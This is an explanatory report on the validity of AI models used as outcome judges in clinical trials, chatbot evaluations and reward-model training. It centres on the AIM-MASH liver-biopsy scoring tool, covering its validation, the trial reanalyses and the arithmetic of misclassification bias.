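# AI models as judges of whether a treatment worked: the measurement validity problems

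## What an AI outcome judge does, and the terms for its errors

An AI outcome judge is an AI model that decides how the cases in a study turned out. The study tests a treatment, such as a drug, a new prompt for a chatbot or a round of training for a language model. It compares at least two groups, called arms, one that gets the treatment and one that does not. The difference in outcomes between the arms is the estimate of the treatment's effect.

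Some outcomes take little judgment to measure, such as a weight on a scale or whether a multiple-choice answer matches the key. Others require someone to read and decide, such as whether a hospital record shows that a patient had a heart attack or which of two essays is better. People used to make these decisions, but in a growing number of studies an AI model now makes them, and the estimated effect of the treatment depends on what it decides.

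### Three settings

When a patient in a heart drug trial arrives at a hospital with chest pain, someone must decide whether it was a heart attack under the protocol's definition. Usually a clinical events committee, a panel of physicians, reads the records and decides which events count. *Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’* describes the process for one trial on stopping statins in older patients. Two members separately review every death and every suspected cardiovascular event, without knowing which arm the patient belongs to. If they still disagree after discussing a case, a third member reviews it without seeing their verdicts and makes the final decision. An AI judge does the same reading. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials*, Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues (2025) had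 a language model from OpenAI classify the deaths, possible heart attacks and possible strokes in a trial of 5,661 patients that compared two heart drugs. Researchers estimate a drug's effect from the number and timing of the accepted events in each arm.

A company might rewrite its chatbot's prompt and want to know whether the answers improved. It puts the same 500 questions to the old and new versions, and a language model reads each pair of answers and picks the better one. If the new version wins 290 times, its win rate is 58%, and the company attributes the 8 points above an even split to the new prompt. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Zheng and colleagues coined the term in 2023, in work that also introduced MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two widely used chatbot comparisons. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge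 in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found that the strongest models then available, such as GPT-4, agreed with human judgments more than 80% of the time on tests in English.

In training, the judge's score becomes part of the treatment. The standard method, described in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank sample answers from a language model, and developers use the rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. They then adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After the ranking stage, nobody needs to read the answers. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, the developers had a dataset that included human preferences, but they used only its prompts in this stage, and an openly available reward model supplied every reward. They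 also monitored training by checking the reward model's score on a separate set of prompts every five steps. The two arms being compared are the model before and after training.

The chatbot and training settings increasingly overlap. Some newer reward models write a critique before giving a verdict, an approach that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces to LLM-as-a-judge. A general-purpose language model can also supply the reward directly. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), one such model checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the result feeds directly into training, where even small consistent scoring errors can grow. A reward model's mistake therefore changes the system under test, whereas a committee's mistake about a heart attack leaves the drug unchanged.

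### Why AI models replace people, and how often

The most obvious reason to use an AI judge is cost. The American College of Cardiology's *AI and The Changing Landscape of Clinical Trials* (2026) describes committee review as labour-intensive, expensive and slow, in a field where large trials cost more than $35,000 per participant on average. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that in one heart trial, a workflow that sent only the uncertain cases to human reviewers cut manual effort by 84%. For chatbots, the main reason is scale, since a team may want to test a new prompt every day on thousands of conversations. Training a model all but requires an automated judge, because the process needs a score for each answer as the model produces it.

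Human readers are also inconsistent. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, three senior cardiologists sorted 30 written patient cases into risk categories and initially disagreed on three. The US drug regulator cited variable scoring by experts as one reason for approving an AI tool that scores liver biopsies in trials (FDA, 2025). A model with fixed settings should apply one standard to every case, but that standard may be wrong.

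The extent of the replacement varies by setting, and in drug trials it is at an early stage. The liver tool was the first AI drug development tool the regulator qualified, in December 2025, and pathologists still accept or reject each of its scores. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* (2026), which summarizes an expert meeting held in January 2026, lists the adjudication of selected endpoints among uses that have succeeded "but not at scale". It groups adjudication with low-risk operational tools, but it also classes any application that directly affects endpoint determination as high-risk and in need of rigorous validation. The field has evidently not settled whether an AI events committee is low-risk or high-risk. Sneha Jain, a Stanford cardiologist interviewed by the American College of Cardiology, expects automated adjudication to be standard practice by 2030.

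AI judges are already common in research on language models. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. AI judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the AI judge against human evaluation. The shares are lower for benchmarks (standardised tests for models), because many benchmark questions have a single correct answer that a program can match. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that 17.1% of 445 benchmarks published up to 2024 used an AI judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

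Companies seem more cautious than researchers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Of the 31 teams that answered the relevant question, 52% used an AI judge and 74% had people check the outputs. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, but every team interviewed about its AI judge paired it with human review. There is no comparable count for training, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls learning from human feedback the dominant technique for making a raw language model fit for use, and the standard form of that technique includes a reward model.

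### The terms for a judge's errors

Researchers identify a judge's errors by comparing its output with a reference standard, a set of labels that usually comes from human experts. In the risk-category study, the reference standard was the 30 categories on which the three cardiologists finally agreed, including the three that they had to settle by discussion. Researchers often call such labels the gold standard, but the labels contain errors of their own, and the procedure for producing them is often unclear. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that only around half of the papers they analysed gave the guidelines for their human evaluation or justified the qualities that people rated.

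In a hypothetical example, an AI judge and a committee both review 1,000 suspected heart attacks, and the committee's decisions are the reference standard.

| | Judge: heart attack | Judge: no heart attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee: heart attack | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Committee: no heart attack | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true events that the judge marks as events, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it marks as non-events, here 760 of 800, or 95%. When the outcome is a success, such as a solved problem, sensitivity applies to true successes and specificity to true failures. Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall".

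A judge's sensitivity and specificity can differ widely, and a single accuracy figure hides the difference. In *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026) compared their system with human adjudication and found that it correctly classified 86.4% of the events and 99.4% of the non-events. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) reports how an AI judge and human reviewers assessed one business agent's conversations. Measured against separately reviewed labels, the judge was right about whether the agent had completed its task in 75.6% of cases, and the human reviewers in 67.9%. But the judge's sensitivity was only 53.8%, against 73.1% for the reviewers, so it missed nearly half of the completed tasks. Its specificity was higher, at roughly 87% against 65%, calculated from the published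 figures. Which of the two is the better judge depends on which mistake does more damage. These results also come without confidence intervals, so the gaps may be partly due to chance.

Raw agreement in the invented example is 94%, since the judge and the committee give the same verdict in 180 + 760 cases. That sounds impressive until one notices that a judge that rejected every case without reading it would agree 80% of the time. Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own overall share of yes and no verdicts:

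κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here the judge labels 22% of cases yes and the committee labels 20% yes, so p_e = 0.22 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.668, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.82. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, while the judge that rejects everything has a kappa of 0. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. Mei and colleagues trained annotators to answer yes-or-no questions about research papers, and the annotators agreed with the lead authors 81% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51.

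Heart trials usually report a treatment's effect as a hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two arms among patients who have not yet had one. If 0.9% of such patients in the treated arm have a heart attack each month, against 1.0% in the control arm, the hazard ratio is 0.90. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the treated patients did better. The calculation uses only events that a judge has accepted, so it includes the judge's errors.

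### Reliability, agreement and validity

When people say that a judge "works", they may mean that it gives consistent results (reliability), that it matches the reference standard (agreement), or that it measures what it is meant to measure (validity).

Reliability is the easiest to test, by running the judge several times on the same cases and checking whether its verdicts stay the same. It is also the easiest to achieve, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly reliable. Some real judges tend towards this. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI judges to rate story ideas on a seven-point scale, and two of them each put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. A judge can also make the same mistake consistently. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and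 Hughes (2026) found two judges with a repeat reliability above 0.95 that still favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. For both judges, one position's share of wins was more than ten percentage points away from an even split.

Sensitivity, specificity and kappa measure agreement with a chosen reference. Validation usually stops there, even though a judge can match the reference for the wrong reason. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLJ Cards* that such agreement captures only one aspect of validity. They use a definition from the social sciences, in which a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the concept it is supposed to assess.

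Suppose a company runs a support chatbot and uses an AI judge to decide whether each customer's problem was solved. Unknown to the company, the judge marks a conversation as solved whenever the chatbot's last message announces a fix. The company checks the judge on 200 conversations with the old version, of which human readers rate 100 as solved. The chatbot announced a fix in 95 of those and in 5 of the other 100, so the judge agrees with the readers 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. It also gives identical verdicts on every rerun. The company then tests a new prompt that instructs the chatbot to end each conversation by confirming that the problem is fixed. The true success rate stays at 50%, but the judge reports 100%, and the company concludes that the prompt doubled its success rate. The check missed the judge's flaw because announced fixes and real ones nearly always occurred together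 in the old conversations, whereas the new prompt made the chatbot announce a fix whether or not the problem was solved.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges on whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The researchers edited some claims only in wording and made small changes to what others asserted, for example by dropping a "may" or widening the population. Human annotators decided which edits ought to change the verdict. With the judges set to comparable levels of stability, they correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the wording edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The paper also shows why ordinary checks could miss this. In five public sets of labels, simple predictors that used only surface features of the text reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, so a judge can match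 a fair share of labels without grasping the content. The 31.9% applies to one rather subtle task, and a judge that overlooks a missing "may" could still be good at spotting a wrong dosage.

A judge's agreement rate alone does not show whether the conclusion about the treatment is correct. The support chatbot's judge had 95% agreement but produced a false effect of 50 percentage points. The AI judge of Marti-Castellote and colleagues matched the committee on only 76% of possible heart attacks, yet the estimated hazard ratio for deaths, heart attacks and strokes together was 0.91 with the judge and 0.90 with the committee.

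## What agreement with human experts shows

The usual argument for an AI judge is that it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, so its verdicts must be about as valid as theirs. AIM-MASH, the liver-biopsy tool that the FDA qualified in December 2025, is a good test of this argument because its maker, the US company PathAI, checked it against expert panels on a large scale. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, qualified it in early 2025 and explained its reasoning at length in *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025).

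According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the US qualification covers selecting patients for a trial and assessing the primary or secondary endpoints that support accelerated approval. The tool's scores could therefore help decide whether a drug reaches the market.

### How AIM-MASH scores a biopsy

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), formerly called NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Older documents call the tool AIM-NASH. MASH can lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer, but this takes years, so drug trials rely on biopsies as an early sign of whether a treatment works. Each patient has a small sample of liver tissue taken before treatment and another later, often after about a year.

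The tissue is scored on four features: steatosis, or fat, from 0 to 3; lobular inflammation from 0 to 3; ballooning, meaning swollen and damaged liver cells, from 0 to 2; and fibrosis, or scarring, from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis. The definitions leave room for judgment. For example, a ballooning score of 1 means "few" ballooned cells and 2 means "many". The trial then uses the scores to determine outcomes. "MASH resolution" requires a ballooning score of 0 and an inflammation score of 0 or 1, and "fibrosis improvement" requires a drop of at least one stage. Trials usually also require that fibrosis has not worsened for the first outcome, and that MASH has not worsened for the second.

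AIM-MASH works in two stages. In the first, image segmentation, neural networks label every pixel of a scanned slide as fat, inflammation, ballooned cell, scar tissue and so on, except in blurred or folded areas. PathAI trained these networks on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. In the second stage, another network, trained on whole-slide scores by ten pathologists, converts the map of labelled regions into the four scores. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) explains that this network first produces a continuous value and then cuts it into grades, so that any steatosis value between 1 and 2 becomes grade 1.

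Some pathologists consistently score higher than others. During training, the scoring network estimates a separate bias for each of the ten pathologists, and the tool leaves those biases out when it scores a new biopsy. The resulting score is roughly what an average member of the group would give. But the network can estimate a pathologist's bias only from that person's differences with the other nine, so this correction cannot remove a mistake that all ten make.

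### The validation study

The main validation used 1,501 biopsies from three completed drug trials. Five pathologists, in two panels, supplied the reference standard. Two of them read each biopsy separately. If they disagreed about a feature, a third, who served on both panels, read it without knowing their scores. If the third reader's score matched neither of theirs, the panel discussed the case. If they still disagreed, which was rare, the third reader's score stood.

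PathAI then compared three kinds of reading with the panel's scores. Eight pathologists read the biopsies unaided, with at least three reading each biopsy. Six pathologists read them with AIM-MASH's scores available, and the algorithm also scored them alone. In *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool*, Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues (2025) also compared the panel's scores with the median of the unaided readers' scores for each biopsy, which treats those readers as a second human panel. The figures below are all weighted kappas, which count a two-point disagreement as worse than a one-point disagreement.

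| Agreement with the reference panel (kappa) | Unaided pathologists | AI-assisted pathologists | Algorithm alone | Second human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

AI-assisted pathologists agreed with the panel clearly better than unaided ones on inflammation and ballooning, the two features that people find hardest to score. On steatosis and fibrosis there was practically no difference. All four results met PathAI's preset target of a kappa no more than 0.1 below that of the unaided readers. The company justified this margin partly by noting that the bands statisticians use to label kappas "moderate" or "strong" are each 0.2 wide. The width of those bands does not show how much a kappa 0.1 lower could change a drug's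 estimated effect.

The second human panel is a harder standard than individual readers, and probably a fairer one. The EMA pointed out that the tool and one pathologist are meant to replace a panel of three, so the tool's agreement with the panel matters more than its lead over individual readers. On steatosis and fibrosis, the two human panels agreed with each other better than the AI-assisted readers agreed with the reference panel, though the gap was within the 0.1 margin. On inflammation, the AI no longer had a lead. Much of its advantage over individuals therefore seems to come from averaging, since training a network on ten pathologists reduces the effect of personal habits, as does taking the median of three people's scores.

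The tool was more consistent than pathologists. It gave identical scores when it processed the same image repeatedly. Its scores for each feature matched 93% to 96% of the time when technicians rescanned the same glass slides on one scanner on different days, and 85% to 91% of the time when three laboratories scanned them. Pairs of unaided pathologists gave the same score only 45% of the time for inflammation and 70% for steatosis, with the other two features in between. The tool's score for a slide can still change when a different laboratory scans it, even though its scoring has no randomness.

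Some of AIM-MASH's errors leaned in one direction, which a kappa cannot show. The EMA asked for a breakdown, which showed that the tool's sensitivity for fibrosis stages 2 and 3 was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of unaided readers, but its specificity was 8.6 points lower. It placed more patients in those stages, both correctly and incorrectly. It was also worse than unaided readers at recognising stage 1. If that pattern is real, some patients whose scarring recedes from stage 2 to stage 1 will appear not to have improved. The EMA thought it debatable whether the pattern was systematic or due to chance.

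The study also included few biopsies from the healthy end of the scales. Only 0.8% had an inflammation score of 0, and 0.9% had no fibrosis. PathAI replied that this reflects the patients who enter MASH trials, which is true at enrolment. But a successful drug moves patients towards those scores, so the study provides the least information about biopsies from patients whose treatment worked best.

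These results support only the claim that, on typical trial biopsies, AIM-MASH agrees with a panel about as well as a good individual reader does, and better on two features. To conclude that it validly measures whether a drug worked, one must also assume that the panel is right and that the tool's mistakes are equally common among treated and untreated patients.

### An imperfect reference standard

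A separate part of the validation shows how uncertain the reference is. Three specialist pathologists looked at 160 small areas of tissue and decided whether each contained any ballooned cells, a feature on which MASH resolution depends. One saw them in 44% of the areas, another in 58% and the third in 69%. At least one pathologist saw ballooning in 118 areas, but all three saw it in only 65.

When a reference standard contains errors, agreement with it can understate or overstate a judge's accuracy. Suppose an expert panel is wrong about 10 of 100 patients. A perfect judge would agree with the panel on only 90. Another judge might repeat all ten of the panel's mistakes and add three of its own. It would be right about only 87 patients but agree with the panel on 97, so a comparison with the panel would rank it above the perfect judge.

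AIM-MASH could benefit somewhat from this effect. PathAI drew the pathologists who trained the scoring model and the panel that set the reference standard from its own network of contributors, and it chose the panel partly for the results of their earlier work for the company. If these pathologists share a convention about which cells count as ballooned, the AI has learned it too, and agreement on it would be counted as accuracy in the validation. The comparison between the AI and the unaided readers may still be fair, because those readers came from the same network.

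PathAI conceded in its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), written for the European regulator, that for some features the AI's overly high and overly low scores did not fully balance out. It added that individual pathologists show the same kind of imbalance, and that two expert panels probably would too. For example, a panel of two conservative pathologists might settle on lower ballooning scores than a panel of two less conservative ones. This is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it weakens the case for treating any one panel's scores as the truth.

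Specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. In *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey*, Elangovan, Akbary and colleagues (2026) asked whether liver histology, the study of tissue under the microscope, is an imperfect gold standard for evaluating MASH. Of the 23 liver physicians, 20 agreed, as did 8 of the 13 pathologists. The groups are small, and about a third of the invited pathologists did not take part, but pathologists, who read the biopsies, appear to trust them more than the physicians who receive the results do.

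Agreement with pathologists can justify using an AI judge as long as both reach the same conclusion about a drug. Regulators already accept drugs based on pathologists' scores, with whatever conventions those contain, so a tool that reproduces the scores more consistently would be an improvement. But when the AI and the pathologists reach different conclusions, someone has to decide which is right, and the AI's past agreement with pathologists can't settle that.

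### What the reviewing pathologist adds

Both regulators qualified AIM-MASH as an aid to a pathologist, and the FDA describes pathologists as "fully responsible" for the final interpretation. PathAI's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* (2020) had initially proposed a more ambitious use of the AI measurement, as a surrogate endpoint that stands in for clinical benefit a trial would take years to observe. The letter listed full automation without human error among the measurement's advantages.

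In practice the pathologist changes very little. The kappas of the AI-assisted readers and of the algorithm alone differ by less than 0.02 on every feature. This is mainly because a pathologist who disagrees with the AI by one point can record the disagreement, but the AI's score stands. Only a difference of two points or more sends the case to a second pathologist and can change the result. In the validation study, one-point disagreements occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and two-point disagreements in 0.3% to 1.8%.

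A one-point difference can decide whether a patient counts as a success. Suppose the AI gives a biopsy a ballooning score of 0, but the pathologist sees a few ballooned cells and would score it 1. The trial records the disease as resolved if the other criteria are met, even though the pathologist's score means it has not resolved. Since ballooning has only three grades, the pathologist can overrule the AI only when one of them sees no ballooned cells and the other sees many. The same applies to fibrosis, where a one-stage change can be enough to meet the endpoint.

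The rule is sensible because letting every pathologist adjust every score would bring back the personal differences that the tool is meant to remove. The pathologist still has useful work to do, such as rejecting a poor sample, asking for a new stain or scan, and noticing signs of another disease. But because AI-assisted readers can seldom change a score, their agreement with one another is weak evidence of accuracy. On the 70 to 80 slides that several of them read, their kappas with one another were between 0.91 and 1, while those of unaided readers ranged from slightly below 0 to about 0.73.

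The EMA advised drug companies to check whether a drug's effect changes depending on how they handle the rejected slides. Rejections are so rare that their handling can hardly change a result. The one-point disagreements could be more informative. PathAI already plans to monitor how often they occur, and a trial could count them separately in each arm. If blinded pathologists thought the AI's ballooning score was too low in 20% of treated patients but only 8% of placebo patients, that would suggest the AI was overstating the benefit. Finding no such gap would be weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the pathologists see the AI's score before they form their own view.

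### Trials in which the AI and the pathologists differed

PathAI and several drug companies have used AIM-MASH to reanalyze biopsies from finished trials. The algorithm scored the biopsies without a pathologist's review, and its scores sometimes changed the results.

The clearest case is FALCON 1, a trial of the drug pegbelfermin in patients with stage 3 fibrosis. Patients counted as responders if, after 24 weeks, either their fibrosis or their MASH had improved and the other had not worsened. The difference between the drug and placebo was statistically significant with the AI's scores but not with the trial pathologist's, although both sets of scores favored the same group. Quite a small change in the estimate can make a result significant, but a company deciding whether to continue with a drug could well act on whether the result is significant.

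Iyer and colleagues reanalysed ATLAS, a trial in patients with advanced fibrosis that included a combination of two drugs, cilofexor and firsocostat. The table gives the share of patients in the combination group who responded and the odds ratio, which is the odds of a response with the drugs divided by the odds with placebo. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drugs had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

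| ATLAS endpoint | Pathologist: response rate | Pathologist: odds ratio (P) | AI: response rate | AI: odds ratio (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity score down by 2 or more | 35% | 5.7 (0.005) | 60% | 5.1 (0.0006) |
| Fibrosis improvement | 19% | 2.2 (0.196) | 27% | 2.2 (0.152) |
| MASH resolution | 5% | undefined (0.155) | 24% | 2.7 (0.101) |

(The activity score is the sum of the scores for steatosis, inflammation and ballooning.)

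The resolution rate in the treatment arm was 5% when the pathologist read the biopsies and 24% when the AI did, but the difference in the comparison with placebo is much less striking. The pathologist found no resolutions in the placebo group, so the pathologist's odds ratio is undefined. The AI found some, about 10% by a rough calculation from its odds ratio. The gap between the arms was therefore around 14 percentage points with the AI and 5 with the pathologist, and neither was significant. The odds ratios for the other two endpoints barely changed. For the activity score, the AI's extra responders made the estimate more precise but did not make the effect larger.

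In a trial of semaglutide in patients without cirrhosis, the benefit grew steadily with the dose in the AI's scores but not in the pathologists'. The AI's scores also showed a considerably smaller effect at the lower doses. In a second semaglutide trial, in patients with cirrhosis, the AI found fewer improvements in fat, inflammation and ballooning in both arms than the pathologists did, but the trial's conclusions stayed the same.

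For resmetirom, the first drug approved for MASH, AI scoring mostly confirmed the pathologists' results. The phase 2 trial is especially useful because two pathologists had scored it separately. On the activity score, the drug's advantage over placebo was 30 percentage points according to the main pathologist, 23 according to the second and 22 according to the AI. Replacing the main pathologist with the AI therefore lowered the estimate by 8 points, while using the second pathologist instead lowered it by 7. On MASH resolution, the three differed by only a point or so. The AI's results were slightly less statistically significant than either pathologist's on both endpoints. In the phase 3 trial, the AI recorded somewhat lower response rates than the pathologists in both the drug and placebo groups, but the drug's benefit was clear with either method.

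### Less noise or new bias

PathAI explains results such as FALCON 1 by saying that the AI removes noise. If a pathologist's scores vary at random, some patients who improved will appear unchanged and some who did not will appear better, and both mistakes make the trial arms look more alike. In its 2020 letter, the company said that pathologists disagree with their own earlier scores 15% to 50% of the time, a rate about the same size as the drug effects that trials hope to detect. By this reasoning, a more consistent judge should reveal real effects that the noise had hidden.

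Alternatively, the AI may introduce an error of its own that depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug clears fat from the liver without healing the damaged cells, and the network has learned to recognise ballooned cells partly by the fat around them. It would then give treated patients lower ballooning scores, and the drug would appear to have produced resolutions that never happened. Hiding the treatment from the AI would not help, because the misleading signal is in the tissue. Pulaski and colleagues recognise a version of this risk when they say that drugs with new mechanisms could challenge the algorithm. A human reader could make the same kind of mistake, so a disagreement between the two does not show which is biased.

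The reanalyses fit both explanations. We would expect a steady dose response after removing noise, but a bias caused by the drug's effect on tissue would also grow with the dose. Fewer responses in the placebo group could mean fewer random false improvements, or that the AI applies a stricter threshold to everyone.

Other evidence could help show whether the disagreement comes from noise in the pathologist's scores or bias in the AI. For FALCON 1, several more pathologists could independently score the same biopsies without knowing which patients had received the drug. Averaging their scores would reduce noise without using the AI. If the averaged estimate moved towards the AI's, that would strongly support the noise explanation. If it stayed close to the original pathologist's estimate and became more precise, bias in the AI would be the more likely explanation, unless the pathologists all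 shared a bias. Researchers could also follow the patients on whom the AI and the pathologist disagreed and see which assessment better matched the later course of the disease.

### The EMA's argument from changes in both directions

The EMA noted that the AI had strengthened some results and weakened others in the reanalyses, and concluded that there was "no suspicion of introducing systematic bias". This conclusion relies on the assumptions that the results really did change in both directions, that a systematic bias would have moved them all in the same direction, and that the trials were a fair test.

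The observation about direction is broadly correct, but the agency counted changes in response rates as well as changes in the drug's apparent effect. When the AI records fewer responders in both arms, as in the cirrhosis trial, the estimated effect may hardly change. Only the difference between the arms matters for bias in a trial's conclusion. That difference grew in FALCON 1 and shrank for the lower doses of semaglutide and for one endpoint of the resmetirom phase 2 trial, so a narrower version of the observation still holds.

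The assumption about systematic bias is the weak point. It holds for a bias that favours every drug equally, and the mixed results are evidence against a large bias of that kind. But drugs for MASH work in different ways and may alter the tissue differently. If the AI overstated one drug's benefit by 8 percentage points and understated another's by 8, the changes would go in both directions and average zero, but both estimates would be wrong. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, so they could still misjudge each drug.

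The agency reviewed only five trials, all presented by PathAI, and each used the original human scoring as the reference standard. Both the pathologist and the AI can be wrong, so a difference between their results doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The agency also had doubts about the phase 3 resmetirom reanalysis, which covered fewer patients than the published trial, with no explanation of how they had been selected.

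Elsewhere in its opinion, the EMA was more cautious. It discussed the AI's tendency to place patients in fibrosis stages 2 and 3 and compared response rates in two of the validation trials. Both the AI and the unaided readers recorded somewhat more responders than the reference. The EMA called the question of a systematic tendency open, which describes the evidence better than "no suspicion", and suggested that further reanalyses might help.

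### Accuracy in each arm

The most direct check would be to compare the AI with the panel separately for treated and placebo patients. Equal accuracy in the two arms would largely rule out the kind of bias described above, as the next section shows with numbers. The validation biopsies came from drug trials, so this comparison should have been possible wherever the companies supplied the treatment assignments.

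PathAI evidently considered comparing accuracy across treatment groups, because the plan for the clinical validation listed treatment among the subgroups it might examine where the data were available. The EMA reports results by trial, by score level and by whether the biopsy came before or after the start of treatment, but not by treatment arm. Pulaski and colleagues don't report results by arm either.

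Comparing earlier and later biopsies is a partial substitute. In the two trials that had the necessary data, the AI-assisted readers still did better on inflammation and ballooning at both times and stayed within the margin on the other features. This makes it less likely that the tool fails badly on livers that have changed during a trial. But the later biopsies come from both placebo and treated patients, so a drop in accuracy confined to the treated patients might not show in the average.

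In its 2020 letter, the company also proposed comparing treatment groups under manual and AI scoring, as was done in the reanalysed trials. This comparison shows whether the estimated treatment effect differs between the two scoring methods. Measuring accuracy separately in each trial arm would help explain any difference.

### Evidence from the later course of the disease

Some evidence for AIM-MASH does not depend on pathologists' opinions. Iyer and colleagues found that its continuous scores strongly predicted how long patients with stage 3 fibrosis went without disease progression (P < 0.0001). The scores also predicted progression in patients with cirrhosis, though with weaker statistical support (P = 0.03). A tool that had learned only pathologists' habits, with no connection to the disease, could not make these predictions.

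This is better evidence of validity than another kappa would be, but it concerns the continuous scores, while the qualified tool reports the conventional grades. Patients with quite different continuous scores can receive the same grade, so some of the predictive information may be lost. More importantly, a score can predict which patients will get worse and still give a wrong measure of a drug's effect. Patients with extensive scarring have a poorer outlook than those with little, and the tool can rank them correctly even if a particular drug makes scars look smaller on the slide without restoring the liver. The stronger test is whether a drug-induced change in the score predicts a better outcome. In ATLAS, patients whom the researchers classed as responders to the study drugs had a larger continuous change in fibrosis than those on placebo (P = 0.02), but that compares one reading of the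 biopsy with another, not with the patients' later health.

### Locked versions and drift

Even a complete validation would apply only to the version tested. The EMA qualified AIM-MASH in its "locked" state, so the qualification does not automatically carry over if PathAI trains the tool further. The agency has no procedure for amending such a qualification. A company that uses the tool in a trial must therefore document every later change to it when applying for approval of its drug, and major changes may require a new qualification.

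PathAI had already moved from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 during the early verification work, judging the risk low and not repeating the test. It later classed versions 1.2.1, 1.3.1 and 1.4 as low-risk too, in two cases after tests on a limited number of slides. The regulator accepted these decisions but worried that minor changes could add up. The risk is greatest if a new version arrives in the middle of a trial. If the new version scored fibrosis slightly lower, patients whose first biopsy was scored by the old version and second by the new one would seem to improve even without treatment. A placebo group scored with the same switch would reveal the problem, but the extra false responders would still make the drug's effect harder to see.

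Locking the model does not keep its accuracy constant, because the slides can change. The qualification covers only the Aperio AT2 scanner, and laboratories differ in how they prepare and stain tissue. In one of the validation trials, many of the fibrosis slides were faded and several years old, and the AI's scores for them were less reproducible. Future trials may also enrol patients with milder disease, for whom there is little validation data. The EMA warned that a model's performance can decline over time at a rate unknown in advance, and said that managing this decline was still an unsolved scientific problem.

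PathAI's answer is to compare some of the tool's scores with those of expert panels while it is in use, and to investigate any significant shift. This should catch a general decline in accuracy if the panels stay consistent. To catch a decline that affects only the treated patients in one trial, the company would also have to compare the trial's arms.

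## Errors that are equal in both arms and errors that depend on the treatment

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every arm, the judge has equal error, which epidemiologists call non-differential misclassification. This usually makes a treatment effect look smaller than it is. If either rate differs between arms, the judge has arm-dependent error, or differential misclassification, and the estimated effect can be wrong in any direction.

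### How equal error shrinks an effect

In a hypothetical trial of a drug for depression, an AI judge reads each patient's clinic notes after three months and decides whether the patient has recovered. The true recovery rate is 30% in the treatment arm and 20% in the control arm, so the drug's effect is 10 percentage points. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 in both arms.

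With 1,000 patients in each arm, 300 treated patients recover, and the judge marks 255 of them as recovered. It also wrongly marks 70 of the 700 who do not recover, for a total of 325, or 32.5%. In the control arm, it marks 170 of the 200 who recover and 80 of the 800 who do not, for a total of 250, or 25%. The estimated effect is 7.5 percentage points, a quarter less than the real effect of 10 points.

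For any arm in which a share p of patients truly recover, the same arithmetic gives

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Rearranging the terms gives (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p. The part in the first bracket is the recovery rate that the judge would report if nobody recovered, here 10%. With equal error it is the same in both arms and cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

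observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

In the example, the factor is 0.85 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.75. A perfect judge has a factor of 1, and a judge that guesses at random has a factor of 0. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017) use the same formula in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*. In their example, a true difference of 20 points becomes 18 if the judge gets 5% of events and 5% of non-events wrong, and 14 if it gets 15% of each wrong.

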